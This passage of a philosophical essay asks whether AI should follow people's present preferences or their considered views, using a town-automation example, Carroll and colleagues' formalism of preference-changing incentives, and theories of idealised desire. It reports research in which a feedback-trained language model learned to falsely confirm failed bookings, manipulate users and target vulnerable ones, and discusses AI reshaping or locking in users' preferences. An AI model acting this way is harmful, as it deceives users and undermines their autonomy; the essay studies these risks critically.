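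T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>),

so one action can change both the town and the resident.

In the ordinary model, the reward function R determines which policy is best. When a person's preferences can change, her different selves may disagree about which policy that is. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every mental state she could reach. Someone then has to choose an objective U(ξ) that scores the whole course of events ξ, and that choice determines which of her selves count.

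Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even a well-informed person can come to want something else through drift, her own efforts or transformation. An assumption that people whose preferences change are only finding out what they wanted all along leaves out this kind of change. It therefore doesn't spare an AI the choice between present preferences and considered views by giving it a fixed target.

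To say that an AI influenced someone, one also needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare a policy π with an inaction policy π<sub>noop</sub>, under which the AI does nothing. The policy influences the person if

P(ξ<sup>θ</sup> | π) ≠ P(ξ<sup>θ</sup> | π<sub>noop</sub>),

where ξ<sup>θ</sup> is the sequence of her mental states. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is optimal under it does so. This definition includes side effects, so the AI doesn't need any intention to change her.

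They compare eight objectives.

| Objective | What it counts | Incentive to change people |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment | Likely, especially over long periods |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Likely, with even fewer limits |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | Possible, and it can also lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had at each moment without the AI | Possible |
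| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, with any policy that influences them ruled out | None |
| Myopic reward | Her current preferences, one step ahead | Possible |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Possible |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Only where none of them rates the result below inaction |

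Real-time reward scores each of an AI's actions by the person's preferences at that moment. In one example, Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into one, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. In his normal state, he scores doing nothing at 10 and the theories at −100, but once converted he scores the theories at 100. Over two steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. An AI that maximizes total real-time reward will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

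That looks bad, but Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a more benign case. Diana is tired, scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energetic, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would stop the system from converting Bob, although the two cases are mathematically identical. An objective based only on the mathematics has to treat them alike. So the third premise can establish that an AI gains by influencing people, but not whether the influence wrongs them.

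Of the eight objectives, ParetoUD was the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. The name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". The AI may change a person if all of her possible selves would rate the result at least as high as inaction, and among such policies it picks one that no other improves on for one self without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the formalism, make this their main criticism of ParetoUD and prefer to limit how far an AI may move someone:

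Σ<sub>t</sub> d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>]) ≤ B.

Here d measures the distance between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a baseline π₀, and B is the total influence allowed, with a second limit on each step. The baseline could be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor in the case of an AI tutor. This is more practical, but a budget limits only the amount of change, so an AI could use all of B to make someone slightly more gullible.

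### Work at 6 and leisure at 2

Suppose the resident now values a year of work at 6 and a year of leisure at 2. The town's AI could change her values, perhaps through months of friendly conversation, to 3 for work and 10 for leisure. Either way, she takes the option she then prefers.

| | Judged by her initial preferences | Judged by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves her alone and she works | 6 | 6 |
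| The AI reshapes her and she takes leisure | 2 | 10 |

If the council scores the AI by her final preferences, the AI gets 10 for reshaping her and 6 for leaving her alone, so it reshapes her, even if it has no ill will towards her or her job. If the council scores it by her initial preferences, it gets 2 for reshaping her and 6 for leaving her alone, so it doesn't reshape her.

Philosophers disagree about whether a 10 from the later self means more than a 6 from the earlier one. The answer matters for whether reshaping her would be good for her, but it doesn't change the AI's incentive to reshape her, because training rewards the AI based on the raw numbers.

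The council might try to stay loyal to her present preferences by scoring each year by the preferences she holds that year, which is the real-time objective. Suppose reshaping her preferences takes a year, during which she has leisure but still judges it by her old values. Reshaping then scores 2 in the first year and 10 in each later year, while leaving her alone scores 6 every year. The totals are equal at 12 after two years, and reshaping is ahead from the third year on. So an AI that follows her preferences as they change can have the same reason to change them as an AI that the council judges only at the end.

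This is a problem for the argument because "present preferences" can mean the ones she has when the council sets up the AI or the ones she has at each later moment. In this example, the incentive disappears only if the AI keeps following the preferences she had at the start.

Even scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences doesn't always work. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will come to hate the life once he has it. An AI scored by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although this changes his preferences and makes him miserable. The resident avoids this outcome only because she already has the life she wants.

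### Do real systems do this?

Some of the same researchers tested the incentive on language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with normal safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model's tool for booking a trip failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking about the weather in New York. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved properly with the rest.

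The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing in safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations. This helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because language models played the users, the results show that training can produce manipulation when it is rewarded, but they are much weaker evidence of how often real people would reward it. A false booking confirmation also changes what someone believes rather than what she wants, though the formalism counts both as part of θ.

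Evidence from real users indirectly supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to weaken people's hold on their own beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so a developer who trained on those ratings could reward the wrong behaviour. The finding is a correlation, and people may rate a conversation highly because it dealt with something important to them.

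Both findings are also a problem for the view they seem to support, because a thumbs up is itself a present preference. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that training on short-term approval reinforces agreement and validation even at the expense of longer-term outcomes. The resident's rejection of automation is a more serious answer than a click after a pleasant chat. But a council that tells engineers to "follow what people want now" may well get a system trained on clicks, because clicks are the data companies have.

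### When she changes without the AI

Suppose the council scores the AI by the resident's initial preferences, and the AI doesn't try to change them, but they change anyway. Her children leave home, a friend falls ill, and after some years she values work at 3 and leisure at 10. The AI could have produced the same values by influencing her, but in this case her own experience changed her. The AI keeps finding her shifts at the bakery because her old preferences put work at 6 and leisure at 2. By her new preferences, she gets 3 a year when she could have 10.

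Worse, the AI may try to prevent the change. If it can foresee that she will take leisure once she prefers it, it gains by keeping her preferences as they were, since taking leisure would lower the score under those preferences from 6 to 2. For example, it might never mention that the bakery offers sabbaticals. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work, an AI scored by his initial preferences keeps him one, and makes him one again if he recovers.

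The natural shifts objective handles the resident's case better. It scores the AI by the preferences she would have reached on her own, so she gets leisure once she has come to want it, and the AI gains nothing by making her want it sooner. But someone has to estimate how she would have changed without the AI, which nobody can observe after she has used it daily for years. The objective also does not reward the AI for helping her become wiser than she would have been alone.

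An assistant could also serve her old tastes without any such incentive, if it lost track of the change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests for this by simulating months of conversation in which life events change a user's preferences. The wrong answers include the user's earlier preferences, so researchers can see when a model relies on an outdated one.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what this kind of lag could do over time. Their work at Google DeepMind draws on Kanwal and Tran's and extends the question to whole populations. Each simulated person has an assistant with a picture of her values, which it updates at speed λ. The assistant pulls her towards that picture with strength α, while experience pulls her at rate w towards the values that best suit her surroundings. If the surroundings drift steadily, a single person with an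 assistant ends up behind them by

(1/w)(1 + α/λ)

steps. At the model's default settings, w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, she is 40 steps behind, and without an assistant she would be 20 behind. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the 40 to 24.

A sudden change can do more damage. In one simulation, people under a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly from a large shock, while people under a strong one (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because they and their assistants still agreed, and use depends on how well the two agree.

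Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards old values, so their model can show how much lag a given pull would cause but not whether real assistants exert one. The model also assumes that the values that suit people's surroundings serve them best. It would classify a resident who still valued work after her town automated as maladapted, though she might be right to value it. The researchers say they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

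In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with different opinions and personalities. They preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy and persuasive. If an AI designed to suit the resident's present outlook mostly agrees with her, she may find that outlook harder to outgrow.

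The same thing might happen to a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes an AI that learns from people's opinions and gives them a summary. Each person treats the summary as independent evidence, but it already includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. If the AI gives each of n people weight a, and each person gives the AI weight b, the group is certain never to settle on the truth once n × a × b is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough.

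This theorem concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies to the resident's belief about how people without jobs fare, but not directly to her liking for work. In real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions came out, as their hypothesis predicts. They also found some increases, and the changes may have occurred because people used the new versions for different tasks.

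### Asking again

The obvious remedy for lock-in is to ask people again. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that as models, laws and attitudes change, developers may need to consult the affected population periodically, for example through votes, and update their systems to match. If the town held a vote every two years, the resident who matured on her own could tell the AI that she now wants leisure.

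Carroll and colleagues doubt that regular consultation is always enough. A person whose preferences an AI has already locked in may say, when asked, that she wants to stay as she is. Regular consultation also brings back the incentive from the third premise, because an AI that can plan past the next consultation gains by influencing people to give answers that are easier to satisfy.

This explains why the two models seem to have opposite implications. Tomašev and colleagues find that faster updating reduces lock-in, but their assistants don't plan. They follow people's values and influence them with a fixed strength. An assistant that planned ahead and was rewarded according to the updated values would have an incentive to steer them, and faster updating would strengthen that incentive by shortening the lag. The council could reduce the incentive by keeping the AI out of the vote and not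 rewarding it for the result, but residents would still have spent two years talking to it before they voted.

### Are there present preferences to follow?

So far the resident's numbers have been firm, but her 2 for leisure may be little more than a guess. She has never lived in a town without paid work, and researchers have found that people often make up such preferences when asked.

A defender of present preferences can reply that her 6 for work rests on years of experience. As with the experience machine, caution about giving up something she knows needn't be status quo bias. That seems right, but it only supports respecting a refusal. If she had said yes because she pictured a long beach holiday, her answer would be just as uninformed, and the council could do irreversible harm by acting on it. Present preferences about unfamiliar futures are therefore a better reason for keeping people's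 lives as they are than for changing them.

Her answer may also be unstable, so the council should ask her several times before relying on it. Considered views could be just as unstable, so instability isn't a particular reason to reject present preferences.

The objection that other people have already shaped what the resident wants is harder to answer. Her parents praised hard work, her employer had an interest in praising it too, and advertisers influenced what she wanted to buy. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing an AI's influence with no intervention works badly where people's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. In those cases, leaving people alone may keep them less free. Still, earlier influence on the resident doesn't entitle the council to influence her too. Other people have shaped everyone's preferences, and if that were enough to disqualify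 them, no one's preferences could be grounds for refusing anything.

That reply fails if the AI did the shaping. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts users' preferences toward its own objectives while appearing to serve them. If the council asks the resident what she wants after ten years with such a system and then tells the AI to follow her answer, the AI has in effect written its own instructions. Her preferences protect her best if the council records them before the AI can influence them, though that is also when she knows least about living with it.

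### Deferring to a preference and respecting a refusal

Much of the appeal of following present preferences comes from cases where somebody says no. But the council can respect a refusal without making the preference behind it the AI's goal. An AI that defers to the resident's preference for work tries to satisfy it as fully as it can, so it finds her shifts, argues against automation and perhaps discourages hobbies that might tempt her away. To respect her refusal, it only has to avoid reshaping her or pushing her out of her job for as long as she objects.

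Medicine treats refusals and demands differently. A surgeon shouldn't operate on a competent adult who refuses, even for poor reasons, but a patient's demand for an operation doesn't oblige the surgeon to perform it. Respecting a refusal only requires others to hold back, so it can be justified with less knowledge than meeting a demand. Uncertainty about what a person really wants is therefore a weaker objection to respecting their refusal than to pursuing their preference.

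An AI that respects her refusal to be reshaped, and otherwise helps with whatever she wants at the time, gives her work worth 6 a year for as long as she prefers work. If she later comes to prefer leisure on her own, it gives her leisure worth 10, whereas an AI tied to her initial preferences would have left her with 3.

This is close to the constrained real-time objective, but that objective forbids all influence, including influence she would welcome. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, inaction was the only optimal policy under it. Allowing influence that the user consents to would loosen this constraint. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) reports a suggestion by Gabriel and others that an assistant may propose new behaviour to a user as long as it asks permission first. The resident could then ask the AI to help her enjoy her days off, which would change her tastes with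 her agreement. The formalism can't express such permission directly, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest removing it.

Asking permission has problems too. An AI that asks every morning may eventually get a yes from someone who is just tired of the question, so the council would have to limit how often it may ask. Permission also doesn't resolve Alice's case, because when she orders fast food, the assistant can respect either what she says now or the refusal she made in advance, but not both.

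A refusal also carries less weight the more it binds other people. If the resident declines conversations meant to change her tastes, her neighbours lose almost nothing, and the council seems to have no grounds to insist. If she refuses to let the town automate, she is asking everyone who wants automation to go without it, so her refusal counts as one vote among many. The council could still exempt her personally by letting her keep her job at the bakery. But if her customers start buying from the machines, she will have nobody to bake for, even though no one has overruled her.

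## The case for following considered views

Respecting the resident's refusal protects her from other people's mistakes but not from her own. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't really helped him.

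According to the argument for considered views, the resident is in Fred's position. People want or reject things as they understand them, so on the phone she rejected the automated town as she pictured it. Everyday pictures of a transformed future are thin or wrong. Studying a detailed description and reflecting on it removes some of the error, and people often want to be guided by what they would conclude if they did this. If all four premises hold, an AI system that acts on her survey answer may be giving her what she asked for instead of what she wants, as handing Fred box A would.

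Fred's case is unusually easy, though. He would be disappointed with box A, would have asked for box B if he had known the facts, and would later wish he had. These tests can give different results for the resident. She might still oppose automation if she were better informed, yet be glad of it after living with it for fifteen years. Fred's case supports following her better-informed answer, but it doesn't show that the council should aim to make her glad later.

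### The town she pictures

A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, accepts that she has this desire but argues that it is for the marriage as she falsely imagines it, not as it would actually be. Satisfying the desire may therefore do her no good.

Similarly, if the resident said no because she wrongly thought her share would barely cover the rent, she hasn't rejected the town the council is proposing. The same reasoning applies if she said yes because of the hall's forecast and that forecast was wrong.

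Learning more facts also does less to settle conflicts between values. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. Alfred only needs to learn that fact. In another case, Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't, and no fact about the co-worker will settle which desire should take priority. The resident may need to learn a fact about her rent and also decide how much being needed matters to her.

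On the second premise, the polls about robots and plenty gave some reason to think that people fill in a short description with whatever comes to mind. But even a limited understanding can be enough to reject a future. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. People need to know much more to choose a good future than to rule out some terrible ones. The automated town isn't obviously terrible, so it is harder to accept the resident's refusal without asking about the reasons for it.

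Reflection can remove some kinds of error but not others. The council can check for factual errors by asking residents, before and after the exercise, how large their share would be and who would guarantee it. If more of them answer correctly afterwards, they have learned something, but only about the plan as the council describes it. A change of opinion alone doesn't show this, because people can also change their minds and end up mistaken.

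We can't check our values against known right answers, and the usual advice about reflecting on them sometimes favors vivid imagination and sometimes detachment. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to buy a grand piano, although he knows that the money could save several lives. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would donate it. In another, Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and has to cut off his hand to survive. He needs to think dispassionately, and picturing the cutting more vividly would probably make things worse. Carlsmith asks why calm judgments should count for more than emotional ones. A considered view includes some of each, since the resident first immerses herself and then leaves, but nobody knows the right proportions. A week at home may give her perspective on the charming actors or just make her forget how much she enjoyed the afternoon.

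Much of ordinary life fits the premise that people want to be guided by what they would conclude if they understood more. People facing a hard choice often ask themselves what that would be. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and Sobel says only a "genuinely weird person" would refuse because the resulting desires seemed alien. But the visitor asks voluntarily and still chooses where to eat. Carlsmith suggests that other people have so little interest in the truth that they would shut off inquiry and keep their illusions if given the chance.

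The council can ask residents whether they accept this premise. If a resident wants the council to wait for her considered view, following that view is also what she presently prefers. If her neighbour doesn't want anyone to act on what he would think after a month of counterarguments, the council needs some other reason to act on that view.

### What she would want if she knew everything

One possible reason to follow considered views is that a person's informed desires determine what is good for her, whether or not she wants to be guided by them. Philosophers call this view a full-information theory.

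In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A resident who dreads empty days would repeatedly picture how people with free time spend it. The dread would be rational in Brandt's sense only if it persisted. Brandt considered this kind of reflection value-free because it is supposed to rely only on facts and logic.

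In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) defines a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed, a view Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The informed self advises the actual self rather than choosing what would suit herself, which matters because the two have different needs. A resident who knew everything would have no use for a training course, but she might want her actual self to sign up for one.

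Anyone who thinks a person's desires determine what is good for her still has to explain why desires she doesn't have should count. David Enoch pressed this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), with an example that Sobel discusses. Putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and new batteries would be pointless. Similarly, improving people's desires seems to make sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for them, which better desires would detect.

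Sobel replies that there is a fact to detect, namely what each option would be like, and that no one has to decide beforehand which option is good. He compares this to a careful ice cream tasting. The testers cleanse people's palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a lingering taste of toothpaste affects the first sample. They can do all this without any view about which flavour people ought to like.

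The council's exercise falls short of that standard because the council built a hall for the automated town but none for the town as it would be in fifteen years with paid work. That future is unfamiliar too, since the bakery may have moved or closed for some other reason. The resident has compared an afternoon in one future with a vague idea of the other, so a fairer exercise would let her visit both.

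*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, though Sobel later wrote that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available. One of the paper's examples is a first kiss. To compare all her possible first kisses, a person would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anyone, which she can't do after the first. The order of her experiences therefore affects what she can learn from them.

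If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would come to every life fresh, but she might rank the lives differently from inside each one. Once all her memories returned, she would have to compare the lives, and it isn't clear from which standpoint she would do so.

Connie Rosati makes a related objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that such an adviser could still be possible, because Rosati shows only that she is hard to imagine.

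The resident faces a smaller version of this problem. In the hall she can't feel the satisfaction of finishing a night's baking, and by the time she is back at the bakery her memory of the hall has faded, so she never has both lives vividly in mind at once. She also gets only one first visit. Patil and colleagues' trolley experiment gave weak evidence that people answer differently depending on whether they see the text or the simulation first. The council could send half the residents to the hall before they hear objections and half afterwards, which would show whether the order matters on average. But it couldn't find out what this resident would have said in the other order, and a programme with just six parts can run in 720 orders.

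Rosati's other objection is that people may not care what their informed selves care about. A person's informed self needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. The actual person may lack that empathy, so her informed self's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Rosati also complains that the theory ignores people's ideals about whom to become. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) replies that those ideals are among the person's existing motives, but this helps only if the person already wants to be more considerate. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either is circular or has trouble explaining why informed desires should have any force for actual people.

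A considered view avoids some of these difficulties because it requires much less. Norlin points out that Rosati objects to accounts based on a person who knows everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept one based on what a person is able to know. Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The resident can meet those conditions, but the council has to treat her conclusion as provisional, because her information is limited and she might later learn something that changes her mind.

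### From a first reaction to humanity's wish

Writers on AI have used the idea of informed desire to propose what a system should aim at. Their proposals differ greatly in how far they depart from the person as she is now.

Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* stays very close to her. People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, though they could report many more if somebody asked. Armstrong therefore considers short events, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, that would lead a person to think about an issue and judge it. In simplified notation, an event h brings to mind a mental model M and a judgement J:

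h → (M, J), with J(A, B) = −J(B, A).

If J(A, B) is positive, she thinks A is better than B, whether or not she says so aloud. The size of J represents how strongly she thinks so, though Armstrong admits that this strength is difficult to define.

A one-step hypothetical presents a person with a problem she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The AI estimates how she would first react, without making her any smarter. Each hypothetical event must be brief and the first in perhaps a week, so that earlier questions haven't influenced her. Armstrong wants the AI to reflect her values and to have as little power as possible to change them.

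The AI could estimate thousands of such reactions without asking her. It might consider how she would react to automation if the bakery were exempt, if her friends were still at work, or if her share were doubled, and find that she minds being unneeded much more than being short of money. Armstrong expects some answers to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, with more contradictions on new problems than on familiar ones. He also expects the contradictions to form a pattern the AI can learn from.

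But a first reaction to an unfamiliar problem resembles what the phone survey recorded. A thousand such reactions may show what the resident responds to without showing what she would conclude after weighing them against each other. Armstrong calls the method a "minimum extrapolation", and it seems more useful as material for her to reflect on than as an instruction to the AI.

Yudkowsky would move much further from present preferences. He proposes that AI follow coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew more, he would ask for box B. The clause about being the people we wished we were covers a case in which Fred decides to kill Steve and says that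 Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. Fred's real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of what Fred really wants. The extrapolation includes growing up together because people don't form their values in isolation.

Yudkowsky's AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. It would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably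 a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

Yudkowsky partly retracts this in the same essay. He came to worry that requiring so much agreement would leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt, and decided that these rules might not belong in the starting design. Even the extrapolation is only a starting point, because humanity's extrapolated wish might be to replace it with something else.

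One way to compare such proposals is by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person, which Yudkowsky calls distance. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, she couldn't understand the result at all.

| Approach | What changes about the person | Who does the thinking |
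|---|---|---|
| One-step hypotheticals | She meets a new question | An AI estimates her first reaction |
| Considered view | She gets details, objections and time | She does |
| Brandt's therapy | She vividly and repeatedly pictures all the relevant facts available | She could begin, but would struggle to finish |
| Railton's adviser | She has full information and ideal powers of reasoning | An imagined version of her |
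| Coherent extrapolated volition | She knows more, thinks faster, is who she wishes to be and has grown up further with everyone else | An AI predicts what she and others would wish |

A method that stops at first reactions like the resident's would probably reproduce much of what people wrongly take for granted, which is a serious reason to go further. Many people alive when Yudkowsky wrote could remember when black passengers had to sit at the back of the bus, and he asks which common practices of today will look as bad to later generations. But the method's results become harder to check as it moves further from first reactions.

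Carlsmith illustrates this with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal to the present Joe, beyond saying that it is a bit like happiness. He thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has gone badly wrong.

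### When good procedures disagree

Carlsmith could also have many idealized selves, or "galaxy Joes," who want different things. Two versions of him might read the same books in different orders and end up with different values, even if both eventually learned everything. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would think he had discovered the truth, but today the change looks to him like brainwashing, and he has to decide whether his ideal self would read the novel.

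Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. On this view, her true values are whatever the right idealisation procedure produces, so we can't choose a procedure by how well it detects them. Something else has to determine which procedure is right, and Carlsmith finds problems with each candidate.

Facts about the world don't seem to be enough to determine a person's considered views. With complete knowledge, she could work out how to get what she wants, but not how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Her present attitudes towards reflection may not be enough either. She may be torn between ways of reflecting, or choose differently depending on the weather and what she had for breakfast. Relying on those attitudes also ranks her wishes about how to reflect above everything else she cares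 about, and leaves no room for those wishes to be mistaken.

Asking which procedure a person would choose after idealisation is circular, because somebody must first decide how to idealise her. Picking a procedure she would approve of afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because someone who became an egoist by reading a novel could also approve of having read it.

The same problem could arise in the town without any dishonesty. One organiser might give residents a day in the hall, a session to hear objections and a quiet week at home. Another might present the same facts and objections over a month of meetings with their neighbours. The resident might say yes after the first programme and no after the second, and both answers would count as considered views. If an AI system is told to follow people's considered views, its designers therefore still have to choose how people form those views,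 and that choice could decide the outcome.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't show that reasonable procedures will often disagree, and he allows that they might converge. The council can partly test how often they do by running more than one. If the programmes gave similar results, it wouldn't matter much that no theory had singled out the best.

If the procedures gave different results, the council could act only on conclusions that several of them share. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can treat that as a mistake even though they disagree about much else. The resident might want the training courses to stay open whichever programme she attended. This approach works best for ruling things out. The procedures have to be independent, though, because four programmes that all use the council's forecast will tend to repeat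 any mistake in it. The council also has to decide what to do when the procedures disagree. If paid work continues by default, the rule favours the present arrangement.

Letting people choose their own procedure would give the organisers less power. It won't help a resident who can't choose, and it lets her neighbour pick a procedure that confirms what he already thinks. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests "baby steps", with the person at each stage approving the next. The resident could start by correcting the figure for her rent, then decide whether to hear objections, and after hearing them decide whether to visit the hall. She would never have to trust a version of herself she couldn't understand. Christiano thinks this works well while there are obvious problems to fix, but soon leaves people with hard questions about which kinds of reflection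 are best. He also notes that even the simplest steps involve values.

The council could instead accept that the resident's values allow more than one answer. Many useful concepts are vague, and Carlsmith points out that bald people exist even though nobody can say exactly who qualifies. If a year's leave and another year at the bakery would both be reasonable for her, an AI system can leave the choice to her. Yudkowsky likewise wants an AI to keep options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made yet. Keeping options open is much easier when one person is planning a year than when a town has to decide whether to automate. The council would probably need a vote, and the result would bind people because they accept voting rather than because it reveals what they all wanted deep down.

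Carlsmith's own view is closest to this last reply. He treats idealised selves as advisers whom a person can consult and overrule, because at some point she has to create her values by choosing. This fits with Slovic's account of preferences that people build when asked. It also weakens the original argument for considered views, since the resident then differs from Fred, who only needed to know where the diamond was.

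### A conclusion she hasn't reached

A month of meetings is slow, so the council might prefer to have an AI predict what each resident would conclude. Armstrong and Yudkowsky both rely on such predictions.

Even fairly accurate predictions could give the wrong result. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and after real reflection 5,200 would oppose automation and 4,800 would support it. An AI that is right about 90% of people on each side predicts 4,680 + 480 = 5,160 votes against. It is wrong about 1,000 people but still predicts the correct outcome. If it is right about only 85% of the opponents and still 90% of the supporters, it predicts 4,420 + 480 = 4,900 votes against, and the town automates. A small difference in accuracy between the two sides can reverse a close decision, and nobody would notice unless some residents actually went through the reflection.

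Accuracy isn't the only concern. Suppose a doctor knows that her patient would agree to an operation after an hour's explanation. If the patient is awake and there is time, the doctor still has to give the explanation and ask. She may be able to use a full-information theory to work out what is good for the patient, but that doesn't give her permission to act on it. Similarly, even if Railton is right about the resident's good, the council needs a further argument before it can impose that good on her.

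Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. What he would value under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. If the AI acts on a prediction of what the resident would value without telling her, she has no chance to decide how to respond.

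A resident who reflects for herself can object partway through that the organisers have left something out, and she can give her neighbours reasons that they can answer. But reflection may change her in ways she didn't expect. If the council instead predicts what she would conclude, she stays as she was but can't contest the process. Reflection seems better for an adult who is available and willing to take part, particularly if she can stop whenever she likes.

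Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good. In his view, if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know better what the friend wants.

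Yudkowsky makes an exception for very powerful AI, which he compares to a genie. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because Fred indignantly insisted, Yudkowsky wouldn't call that help. This is persuasive when the wish would kill someone, but it gives the genie a reason to hold back and much less reason to carry out a plan that Fred opposes. The council would also have to take the AI's word for its prediction, and the AI may have its own incentives to predict a convenient answer.

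Predicting people's considered views saves the least trouble where it is safest. If the resident would readily agree once somebody explained the point, the council loses little by explaining it and asking her. Asking her is hopeless when her considered view is far from her present one, but the prediction is then hardest to check, and she would have to accept a result she can't understand.

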